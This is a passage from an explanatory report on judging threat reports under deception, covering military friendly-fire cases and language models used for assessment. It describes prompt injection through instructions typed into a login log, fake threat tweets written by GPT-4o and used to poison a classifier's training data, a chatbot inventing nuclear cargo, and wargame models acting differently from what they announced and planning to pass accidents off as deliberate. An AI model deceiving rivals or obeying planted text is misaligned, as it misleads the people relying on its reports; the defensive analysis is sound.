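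A team that resets the reference whenever it becomes inconvenient is in effect using a moving baseline. The reference period also has to be free of attacks, which may be hard to establish if the adversary started early.

### Remedies and their limits

#### Require positive evidence of deception

A crew that wants to dismiss a report as a trick should point to evidence that a trick would produce and a real threat would not. The mere possibility that the report is fake isn't enough, since almost any report could be. The same test applies when someone suspects that a reassuring sign is a disguise.

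For aviation, EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2024), an earlier version of the 2026 bulletin, lists several signs to look for, namely disagreement between navigation systems, abnormal differences between ground speed and airspeed, and shifts in time or date.

The list also includes false terrain warnings, and AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the FAA's guide does too. False warnings help in recognising spoofing afterwards, but relying on them when a warning sounds is circular. A crew that takes a terrain warning as a sign of spoofing, then dismisses the warning because of the spoofing, would dismiss every true warning too.

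Suppose the designers let the sceptical filter remove an alarm only when a specific sign of deception is present. This sign accompanies 80% of the false alarms and 1% of the real ones. The filter then removes 720 false alarms and one real one, so it is harmful overall only if one miss does more harm than 720 needless responses, compared with 27 before.

A sign of deception justifies dismissing a warning only if it concerns the threat itself. A clock that jumps by several hours shows that someone is spoofing the aircraft's navigation, but there could still be a mountain ahead. A true terrain warning on a spoofed flight would come with the same clock error. Height on the pressure altimeter is better evidence because it bears directly on whether the aircraft could hit anything.

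When a crew proves that a report is false, it should go back to what it believed before the report rather than conclude that it is safe. Pilots who have lost their enhanced warnings still need to check their charts for the minimum safe altitude. An adversary could also plant signs of deception around a real attack, which is a reason to keep watching after dismissing a report.

#### Let suspicion expire

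Suspicion that was justified last year may be wrong now. In the radar station example, 30 of every 44 reports were deceptions, and responding to a deception did 6 units of harm. Given those figures, the chance of a raid was just below the threshold for sending the ships out, so they stayed in port.

If the hostile navy stops faking, only nine raids and five faults remain in every 100,000 hours, so 64% of reports are real. Officers who still use the old figures will put the chance that a report is real at 20% and ignore every report.

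They could instead halve the number of deceptions they assume after every six months in which they find none. After the first six months, they would assume 15 deceptions instead of 30. The chance of a raid would rise to 31% and the threshold would fall to about 19%, so the ships would go.

Six quiet months are weak evidence that the deceptions have stopped. At the old rate, the station would expect only about 1.3 deceptions in that time and would have about a 27% chance of seeing none. An adversary who knew about the six-month rule could also wait for the suspicion to fade and then start again.

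Tying the expiry to an event is better where possible. Distrust of a terrain warning computer could end when engineers have reset and tested it, and distrust of a sensor when they have replaced the failed part. A date is still a useful backstop, because someone must then give a reason to keep the suspicion past it.

#### Review the reports that were dismissed

The sceptical filter removed 840 alarms, 30 of them real. If analysts checked a random tenth of the removed alarms, as they might with low-ranked network alerts, they would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one real one. But they would expect to find only about three, too few to give more than a rough estimate of how many real alarms the filter removes.

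Reviews shouldn't depend on the people who dismissed the alarms to report them, especially once fatigue has set in. EASA recommends that airlines use recorded flight data to find spoofing events. IATA reports a proposal to use the same approach to analyse terrain warnings linked to interference during arrivals and departures. Such records could also show how quickly crews responded.

Reviewers need to examine false accusations as well as missed attacks. If they examine only missed attacks, they will keep lowering the threshold until the system treats too many harmless events as hostile. At a radar station or on a warship, examining false accusations means reviewing the times the crew nearly fired on something harmless, as well as the times it did.

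A review works only if reviewers can eventually find out what happened. After a terrain warning, pilots can land and check a map to see whether there was a mountain. But when suspicious contacts turn back before reaching the harbour, the officers may never learn whether they were decoys or raiders who changed their minds.

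## Dividing the judgement between machine and operator

A crew can weigh a warning against other evidence only if it has the time and authority. Both depend on how the designers divided the judgement between the machine and its operator. The machine may advise and wait for approval, act unless somebody stops it, or act on its own.

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can work in either of the first two ways. In semi-automatic mode it won't fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of Patriot crews after they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

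### What a person can add

An operator who has to approve each response can use information the machine doesn't have, such as news of a late flight or a phone call from the next base. To challenge the machine's classification, the operator needs to see the measurements behind it, what else could have produced them, and how much time is left. This works best when the operator has minutes to decide.

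An operator with only a veto can catch an obvious mistake, but has to notice it first. The operator needs a clear display of what the machine is about to do and why, and a stop control that works in time. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in quickly.

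A veto also doesn't help when the system misses a real threat, because there is no launch to veto. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts how a timing error in Patriot's software let an Iraqi Scud missile through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a patch.

When the machine acts alone, people can contribute only beforehand, by choosing where and when it may fire and what counts as a target. This may still be the best arrangement against a large salvo of missiles. Hawley, who is not enthusiastic about automation, thinks operators could be overwhelmed in such an attack if they insisted on controlling each shot.

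To compare the arrangements, suppose the radar station's software recommends sending the ships for all 44 reports in 100,000 hours. An operator who examines a report rejects it 80% of the time if it is false and 10% of the time if the raid is real. A missed raid does 20 units of harm.

| Arrangement | Total loss if every needless sortie does 1 unit of harm | Total loss if responding to a deception does 6 |
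|---|---|---|
| Software acts alone | 35 | 185 |
| Operator examines every report | 25 | 55 |
| Operator must approve, but doesn't get to a quarter of the reports | 64 | 86 |
| Operator can veto, but doesn't get to a quarter of the reports | 28 | 88 |
| Operator approves three-quarters of the reports without checking | 33 | 153 |

With the original losses, an overworked operator does far more harm when the ships need approval to sail, because an unanswered report leaves them in port during a raid. When deceptions are more harmful, the operator does about the same harm under either arrangement. Designers should therefore choose the default that does less harm when nobody answers.

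The last row shows automation bias, which *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. This operator formally controls every sortie, but three-quarters of the benefit of having an operator is lost.

These figures leave out the time it takes to examine a report. With the original losses, a careful operator saves 10 units in total and approves about eight raids, so delay can add about 1.2 units of harm per approval before the operator does worse than the software alone. If a late response does half a unit of harm per minute, as in the earlier example, the operator has about two and a half minutes for each approval. An operator who wrongly rejects more than about 16% of raids also does worse than the software.

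### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, two British Tornado aircraft were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As one of the Tornados began its descent, the battery's software classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen aboard.

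#### Why a jet looked like a missile

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains that the software's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the measurements the system used.

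The software also factored in whether the aircraft identified itself. In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a radio sends a challenge and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery sent an encrypted challenge, called Mode 4, and got no answer. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is simpler and unencrypted, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it.

The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. Aircrews had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they could follow it only if they knew the equipment had failed. The inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might also have prevented a Mode 1 reply.

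A missing reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is weaker evidence of an enemy when more friendly aircraft are flying. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If IFF failed on one flight in 1,000, about 41 friendly flights would have been silent, so a silent object would more likely have been a friend than one of the nine missiles.

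The rest of the evidence has to come from the flight path. If the missile criteria are so broad that one in ten silent friendly aircraft fits them, about four friendly aircraft will be classified as missiles, making up 31% of all objects classified that way. If only one in 100 fits, the share is about 4%. The Tornado was mistaken for a different kind of missile from the nine, and real missiles of that kind may have been even rarer.

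#### What the crew knew

The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence against an anti-radiation missile, and the inquiry found that the crew had followed them. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained.

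The crew also had little outside information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only contact with headquarters was by radio through another battery nearby. The inquiry thought a better view of the surrounding air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to the Tornado's destruction, which presumably includes the missile's flight. The crew could have made a short radio call in a minute, but hardly in ten seconds. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

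### The Navy fighter

Commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by putting Patriot launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before anything fired, but they left the batteries in automatic mode.

About a week later, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the system was in automatic mode, and only the standby setting was keeping the launchers from firing. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

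The missile carried its own seeker, which searched for the reported target and instead found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot was killed.

A graded response depends on keeping preparation separate from action. Here, the order to prepare was in effect the order to fire, as if the switch that started the ships' engines in the radar station example also sent them out to sea.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not destroying the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and says the crews in both shootings did what the Army had trained them to do. The officer may not have known, or may have forgotten under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode. A display that warned "READY WILL FIRE" would have been more useful than a veto that depended on remembering the mode.

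### What the Patriot investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, counting eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one. But Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one. Ding adds that the battery's radar had locked on to the pilot's F-16 and that nobody was hurt.

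The Board identified weaknesses in three areas:

- Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises.
- Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic way of working suited heavy missile attacks, but not a sky with roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

It recommended fixing IFF, adding safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

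Hawley's 2007 report describes how the Army came to expect too much of its operators. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the Army didn't fully fix the problem or teach crews about it. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but never tested whether they could. Training relied on rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions.

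More training was therefore part of the answer, but Hawley came to doubt that it would be enough. In 2017 he wrote that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. By then the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had taught crews to question its classifications, but similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

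Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether it should have listened. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and automation.

Ding places more of the blame on how the military buys software. Contractors wrote detailed requirements, built the system, and let operators try it only near the end, when changing the basic design was too difficult. This explains why known problems lasted so long, but it explains the Tornado shooting less fully, because that also depended on a broken IFF unit and missing radios.

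Taking away a crew's authority to fire also creates dangers. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for seeking permission to be practical. No more ballistic missiles came during the war, so the rule was never tested.

### The *Gettysburg*

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile hit it, and the other missile narrowly missed a second jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching drones and missiles at the carrier's group, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile.

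U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames the shootdown on too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people on the cruiser didn't challenge the mistake strongly enough. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

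Several sources of information had also failed or were unavailable:

- The ship's IFF had been breaking down intermittently, sometimes showing out-of-date information.
- Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly forces, had failed for about three hours that evening.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, restoring it only shortly before the shooting.
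- The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The operators on duty didn't know that the IFF was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had taken over in a shift change while the jets were returning. Air Force Times adds that the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that the operators thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

A missing reply means almost nothing when the identification friend or foe (IFF) system is broken, but operators who don't know about the fault could easily take the silence as a sign of a threat.

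The investigators still held the commanding officer responsible. They found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he had lost track of the situation. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also blamed the crew's over-reliance on the ship's technology. The published report is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't easily judge how much automation bias and bad equipment each contributed.

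Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but this didn't lead to a quick order to cease fire. Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no such order for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships too. It told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system these ships use.

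### What a crew expecting attack may overlook

The Patriot and *Gettysburg* shootings were errors, not enemy deceptions, but they show what an adversary could exploit. A crew expecting missiles may treat a missing reply as a sign of hostility, so an adversary could try to block replies from friendly aircraft instead of faking an attack. False radar tracks near friendly aircraft might also draw a missile towards one of them, as interference did by accident in 2003.

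In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es in a friendly-fire incident. Press reports attribute the shootdowns to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, although New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* leaves open whether a jet or a Patriot battery was responsible. If a pilot did it, the case provides little evidence about how crews treat an automated classification.

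Planners with more time can also give a single source too much weight. In a NATO experiment in late 2025, planners reportedly preferred one fabricated video to accurate reporting. This account comes from a firm that sells deepfake detection, so it needs independent support. A useful comparison would be with planners who saw a genuine video. If they also gave it more weight than the written reports, the problem would be that video in general is persuasive, not just that planners fail to spot fakes.

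Accident investigations can't show how common automation bias is, because they start from cases that went wrong. Crews may often have stopped a bad engagement without anyone investigating it. To measure the bias, researchers would have to give similar operators the same cases with and without the machine's recommendation, and make some of the recommendations wrong.

### Making disagreement possible

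#### Show the evidence behind the label

An operator who sees only a symbol marked "anti-radiation missile" has little basis for questioning the classification. The display could also show the object's height, speed and angle of descent, how closely they match the criteria for that classification, and whether the match is getting better or worse. In the Tornado's case, a weakening match might have persuaded the crew to wait.

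Extra information takes up space and attention, though. Ding describes an engineer who pressed for the Aegis display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, a detail the *Vincennes* crew later got wrong before shooting down Iran Air 655. His managers objected that the screen had little room and that operators might have too much to read. A designer can use the main screen for the few measurements that would change the decision and keep the rest one step away.

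#### Show what else it could be

The display should also list the most plausible innocent explanations, with the evidence for and against each. The Tornado was following the published height and speed for a return to base. If the battery's software had stored the published return routes, it could have listed "friendly aircraft returning, IFF not working" alongside "anti-radiation missile". Storing the routes in advance would help even when communications failed.

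An adversary who learned the routes could send a drone or cruise missile along one. The suggestion should therefore prompt another check, not clear the object automatically.

#### Show where each input came from

"No IFF reply" can mean that the aircraft didn't answer, that the battery never sent the right challenge, or that the receiver is broken. Those cases need separate labels. Each input should also carry the time of its last update, so that an operator doesn't mistake old information for current.

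Fault warnings should stay on the screen until someone has repaired and tested the equipment. The incoming crew should have to acknowledge them before taking over a shift. That would have addressed a failure on the *Gettysburg*.

#### Record what the operator thought

When there is time, operators can record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The recommendation then can't influence their first view, and reviewers can see whether it changed their minds. For a decision that takes seconds, the system can save the data automatically and the operator can give reasons afterwards.

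The log should record when the operator agrees with the software as well as when the operator overrules it. At the radar station, an operator who overrules the software only twice can't be catching most of the 35 false reports. But the number of overrides is a poor target, since an operator could reach it by rejecting reports of real raids. Reviewers need to compare each decision with what turned out to be there.

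Commanders also have to let people object without punishing them every time they are wrong. One option is to let anyone on the team call a short, time-limited hold that a senior officer must answer. On a warship under missile attack, even a short hold could be fatal, so the crew has to agree in advance when the rule applies.

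## Using language models to assess reports

Threat-assessment systems receive much of their information as written text, such as a patrol's notes, a clerk's record of a phone call, or a researcher's post about a new computer attack. Older software could do little with such text except search it for keywords. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. It can summarise a report, compare it with others and answer questions about it.

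Language models also fail in ways that a radar doesn't. A model receives its operator's instructions and the report as a single text, part of which an outsider may have written. It can produce fluent sentences without evidence, so it can add details that no source supplied. Its built-in knowledge stops where its training data ends, which can make a true report about later events look impossible.

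### Planted text

#### Instructions hidden in a log

Suppose a security team asks a language model to sort failed logins into harmless and suspicious. The log records whatever username each visitor typed. An intruder can type a sentence instead of a name, saying that the next fifty attempts are an authorised test and that the reader should mark them harmless. Ordinary log software would store the sentence as a username, but a language model may obey it because it looks much like the team's own instructions.

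An intruder can type instructions that end up in a log read by a language model. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and attackers use the same method to hijack AI agents through emails and web pages. The intruder doesn't have to break into the log, because the log is designed to record what outsiders type.

#### Fake threat reports

Planted text can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) studied systems that search social media, blogs and hacker forums for news of computer threats. These sources are useful because they can reveal threats early. One earlier project found tweets about flaws up to 148 days before the US vulnerability database published them.

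The researchers started with 11,074 real tweets about security. For each one, a program picked out the three words that most strongly marked it as a security message. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote the text around those words so that it still looked like a warning but no longer concerned security. In one illustration, a notice about "Remote Code Execution", a serious flaw, becomes a notice about a "Remote Configuration Expansion" module, with the same abbreviation and a similar reference number.

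Three security professionals removed 1,340 texts that didn't look like security messages, which left 9,734. The researchers then used three classifiers to predict whether each text was about security. They repeated the test with fakes based on longer, more recent threat reports.

| Classifier | First version of the fake tweets | Refined fake tweets | Refined fakes based on threat reports |
|---|---|---|---|
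| Specialised classifier trained on tweets | 87% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 81% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 74% |

The percentages are the share of fakes that each classifier wrongly labelled as security messages. Every text in the test was designed to deceive, so the percentages don't measure false-alarm rates for ordinary traffic.

The specialised classifier also had a harder test than the other two. The researchers kept refining their instructions to GPT-4o until more than 80% of the fakes got past that classifier, so its 97% is partly a result of that refining. The professionals had also removed the 1,340 weakest fakes. If all of those would have failed to get past the classifier, the rate falls to 85%.

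Even so, the general-purpose models classified most of the fakes as genuine. GPT-4o wrote the refined tweets and then mislabelled three-quarters of them, which is a reason not to rely on a model to detect the kind of fakes it generates.

An attacker can make each fake with a single request to a public chatbot, and so can make many. Suppose 100 true warnings and 100 fakes reach a system each day, and the model passes 90 of the true ones and 75 of the fakes. About 55% of the reports analysts see are true. With 1,000 fakes a day, the share falls to 11%.

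A classifier that only identifies a report's topic can't filter out false or reworded reports. A false claim that hackers are exploiting a well-known product is still about security, so even a perfect topic classifier would pass it on. Shafee and colleagues also made reworded copies of real warnings, and the specialised classifier passed 88% of them. It was right about their topic, but analysts would still have had to read ten versions of each warning.

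#### When the fakes reach the training data

Some systems retrain their classifier on alerts that analysts have confirmed. To test how fakes could affect this retraining, the researchers took 9,402 fakes that the specialised classifier had classified as genuine and added them to its training data in seven rounds, labelled as genuine.

The fakes did little damage at first. The classifier caught 93% of real security messages after the first round, 90% after 4,500 fakes, and 49% after all 9,402. A team that checked its classifier only once, early in the attack, might not have noticed the problem.

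This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that analysts would confirm every fake. The professionals in the study judged only whether the texts looked realistic. The researchers had told them the texts were fake, partly to stop them from checking the claims online. A working analyst could look up the reference number and find no matching record.

### Invented details

A model can produce a false report even when no adversary is involved. In spring 2026, for example, American troops nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because a chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

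Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds that the analyst who used the chatbot worked at Special Operations Command and had given it information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot's answer drew on public sources and classified intercepts.

Accounts differ on who combined the public and classified material. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst supplied the mixture, while Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says the chatbot combined it. This matters for working out what went wrong, because an analyst who supplied the documents could have compared the answer with them, but may never have seen them if the chatbot fetched them. In its summary, The Straits Times attributes the misidentification itself to the analyst.

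According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", but without the cargo list, outsiders can't tell whether the model misread an ambiguous item or made up the connection.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone planted the claim, so checks for forged documents or hostile instructions would probably have found nothing.

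The analyst had also used AI to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which probably made the mistake harder to notice. Officers are used to treating such a report as an analyst's judgement, backed by sources, whereas they can see that an answer in a chat window came from AI.

The claim should also have seemed doubtful because very few cargoes contain parts for nuclear weapons. Even a chatbot that rarely reported such parts by mistake could produce far more false reports than true ones. The Chinese ship may already have been under suspicion, which would make the report more believable, but the report would still have needed support from a source other than the chatbot.

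People who use language models may be less likely to look for that support. Wharton researchers found in January 2026 that users rely on a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong, according to Defense One (2026). This looks like automation bias.

The Indian Express reports that intelligence officials told CNN the rapid adoption of AI was pushing analysts to produce and share reports more quickly, and that one source said similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Hindustan Times reports that the government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. These claims come from anonymous sources, and nobody has published a count of such errors.

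### True reports that look impossible

A model can also reject a true report because the event happened after its training data ended. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described how Google's Gemini 3 refused to accept that the year was 2025. When he showed it recent news as proof, its replies accused him of faking the material with AI. He had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once the model could search, it accepted the date.

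This exchange about the calendar is a single anecdote, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake. In a warning centre, the same mistake could lead a model to dismiss the start of a war as a hoax. Wars, coups and new weapons are the kind of events that a model trained on older text would judge improbable.

An out-of-date prior can make a language model underestimate the chance that a reported event has happened. Suppose a news report is 100 times more likely to appear if an event has happened than if it hasn't. A model whose information is a year old might give the event a prior of 1 in 10,000, and the report would raise that to only about 1%. Someone who had followed the year's news might start at 1 in 100, and the same report would raise that to about 50%.

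A second report from an independent source would bring the out-of-date model to about 50% as well. But no number of reports will change the model's answer if it treats each one as part of the trick. Telling the model today's date and when its training data ends should help, because it can then expect reports of events that are missing from its training data.

Models that accept surprising news too readily have the opposite weakness, since an adversary can plant an article as easily as a tweet. The model should indicate that it can't confirm the event from its own knowledge, then look for a source that can.

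### Reading an opponent's signals

Assessing a report often means judging what an opponent intends. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested this by having the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models were given only verbal descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

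The forecasts were fairly good on average. Claude's were off by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too little aggression and Gemini too much.

#### Trusting a rival's record

The worst mistakes came when a rival changed its behavior. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the nine games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. In the 12 games with a deadline, it escalated sharply as time ran out and won 75% of those it played.

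GPT-5.2's opponents were slow to predict this. In one game, Claude was well ahead on the second-to-last turn. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's "resolve may be cracking". Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a full nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but this had little effect on its prediction, and it forecast only a threat.

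Claude gained from being trusted. Its low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of cases. Its opponents had this record in their memory of the game but didn't adapt. The same pattern appears when a compromised sensor reports accurately for months before sending one false reading that matters.

#### Accident or intention

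Payne's simulation also included accidents. It occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew the escalation was unintended. Its opponent saw the action and had to guess whether it was deliberate. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and models sometimes planned to let their rival think that an accidental escalation had been deliberate.

GPT-5.2 made the reverse mistake about Claude, taking what this report calls a deception for a fault. When Claude repeatedly escalated further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", though Claude's written reasoning described the escalation as a choice.

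GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war. According to the paper's main text, it chose lower levels, 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to 1,000, though a few footnotes describe all-out war as its choice. Gemini's failure to forecast all-out war in those games is therefore less serious than it looks, because nobody could have predicted the accidents. Gemini was still wrong in the game where GPT-5.2 chose 725, a campaign of nuclear strikes, because it had expected a conventional attack.

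#### How far the results carry

The models played only 21 games, and each pair met only six times. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the scenario. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities and described one as unpredictable, so some of the erratic play may have come from following the instructions. No group of people played the same games for comparison.

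The results are more useful for identifying particular errors than for estimating how often a model would make them. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. If a model with that tendency also recommended responses, its operators might never see the option of giving way. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

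### Real events that look like a test

The models in these simulations may have chosen more aggressive actions because the crisis read like a game. Developers test their models on made-up emergencies, fictional companies and practice networks, so a dramatic report can resemble a test. A model that mistakes a real event for an exercise may ignore a true warning, or harm a real organisation by doing something that would have been harmless in a practice environment.

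The usual signs that a report is a test are weak evidence. Odd names, tidy clues and convenient timing also occur in real events, and an adversary can add them. An attacker who knew that a model applied less scrutiny during exercises could label the attack an exercise.

Suppose an AI agent is checking a network for weaknesses and finds a way into a machine that may belong to someone else. The agent estimates a 95% chance that everything is simulated. If the machine is real, breaking in does 1,000 units of harm. Stopping to ask takes time worth 1 unit. Going ahead has an expected harm of 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 units, so the agent should stop and ask. Going ahead would be better only if the agent were more than 99.9% sure that everything was simulated.

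Stopping usually does little damage to the test either, because testers want to see what the system would do in a real case, and an agent that acts as if the case were real shows them.

Treating every exercise as real would be dangerous in a warning centre. In November 1979 the harm came from simulated data that reached live screens. Officers were right to look for signs that the attack wasn't happening, and they did so by checking the sensors. When a report looks like it may be an exercise, a model should likewise check with someone who would know, through a channel the report didn't supply, and keep treating the threat as possible until it gets an answer.

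### What one developer tells its models

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. When a user shares an email or document that contains instructions, the model should treat them as information about the text, not as orders. It should trust a source of information only as far as that source is secure, and never assume that any channel is completely secure.

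The constitution warns that someone may deliberately deceive the model to provoke a harmful intervention, and that this can be hard to detect from within a single conversation. This is one reason it favors mild responses, such as raising a concern or declining to continue, over drastic action. It also asks the model to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is just a test, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real.

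These two pieces of advice agree in practice because both steer the model away from the action that would do the most harm if its guess were wrong. They seem to conflict at first because one encourages doubt about the evidence and the other discourages doubt about the situation.

Holding back when uncertain suits an assistant, because doing nothing usually does little harm. It suits threat assessment less well, because holding back during a real attack also does harm. The system's designers still have to decide what the model should do while it is uncertain. Written guidance also doesn't guarantee behaviour, because developers have to train the model to follow it, and that training can fail in unfamiliar cases.

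### Remedies

#### Keep the report away from the controls

Designers can mark which part of the text is the report and train the model to ignore any instructions in it. This helps, but it depends on the model ignoring those instructions every time, and an attacker can keep trying new wording.

A stricter arrangement separates reading the report from acting on it. One model reads the untrusted report and may only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the time, the place and the number of vessels. Another program, which can raise alerts or send orders, receives the completed form but not the original text. The form has no field for a hidden sentence telling the system to stand down, so that sentence is not passed on to the second program.

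If a planted message falsely reports 12 boats, the form will still record 12 boats. The fake tweets worked without instructions, so the form wouldn't stop them either. A form also loses details that its designers didn't anticipate, such as a fisherman's remark that the boats were oddly quiet.

#### Tie each claim to its source

Many systems let a model search for documents before it answers, which gives it newer information than its training data. The system can also require the model to link each claim to a supporting passage. A separate check then confirms that the passage exists and supports the claim.

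Such links are most useful against invented claims, as with the Chinese ship, and the documents' dates help with surprising news. The links are weaker against planted text, because a link to a forged article still works and ten websites may have copied the same forgery.

Shafee and colleagues recommend an extra verification step early in the process, before fakes can spread. They are wary of relying only on approved sources, which may become outdated or come under an attacker's control.

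Verification can also delay the earliest warnings. In the example with 1,000 fakes a day, the model passed 90 true warnings and 750 fakes. If the team checks these against notices from software makers, it removes 90% of the fakes but also holds back the 20% of true warnings that have no notice yet. The analysts then see 72 true warnings and 75 fakes, so about half of the reports they see are true, compared with about 11% before.

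The 18 missing true warnings are the ones that arrived before anyone else knew, and they were the reason for reading hacker forums. Deleting them would remove much of the system's value. The team could instead hold unconfirmed messages and recheck them daily, starting with those about products it uses. Fewer than 3% of the held messages would be true, so nobody could read them all with equal care.

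#### Do not act on text alone

Under the most dependable rule, a written report can prompt a check, but a disruptive response also needs support from a sensor, an original document or a person who has examined the evidence. A second model reading the same text doesn't count as support, since it may share the first one's errors.

Suppose a model at the radar station finds a message saying that fast boats are heading for the harbour. If such a message is 100 times more likely during a raid, it raises the chance of a raid from 1 in 10,000 to about 1%. That is below the 3.5% needed to start the engines, but it is enough to justify pointing the camera at the area, which takes almost no effort. If the camera shows boats, the station has evidence that no one could fake by typing a message. In the case of the Chinese ship, following the rule would have meant sending someone to read the manifest before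 any aircraft took off.

A phoned warning of a bomb in a station may come with no sensor reading, and waiting for one could kill people. The rule for acting on text alone therefore has to depend on the consequences of a mistake. It is reasonable to clear a building for an hour because of a message, even if most such messages are hoaxes, but not to board another country's ship, because that can't be undone if the message turns out to be wrong.

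## Testing the system against deception

A test should show that the system detects real threats, rejects staged ones, and still accepts true reports after a deception. Testers who score each report separately can easily overlook the last requirement, because the damage from a deception may appear only in how the crew treats the next report.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose testers at the radar station try two systems on the same 400 cases.

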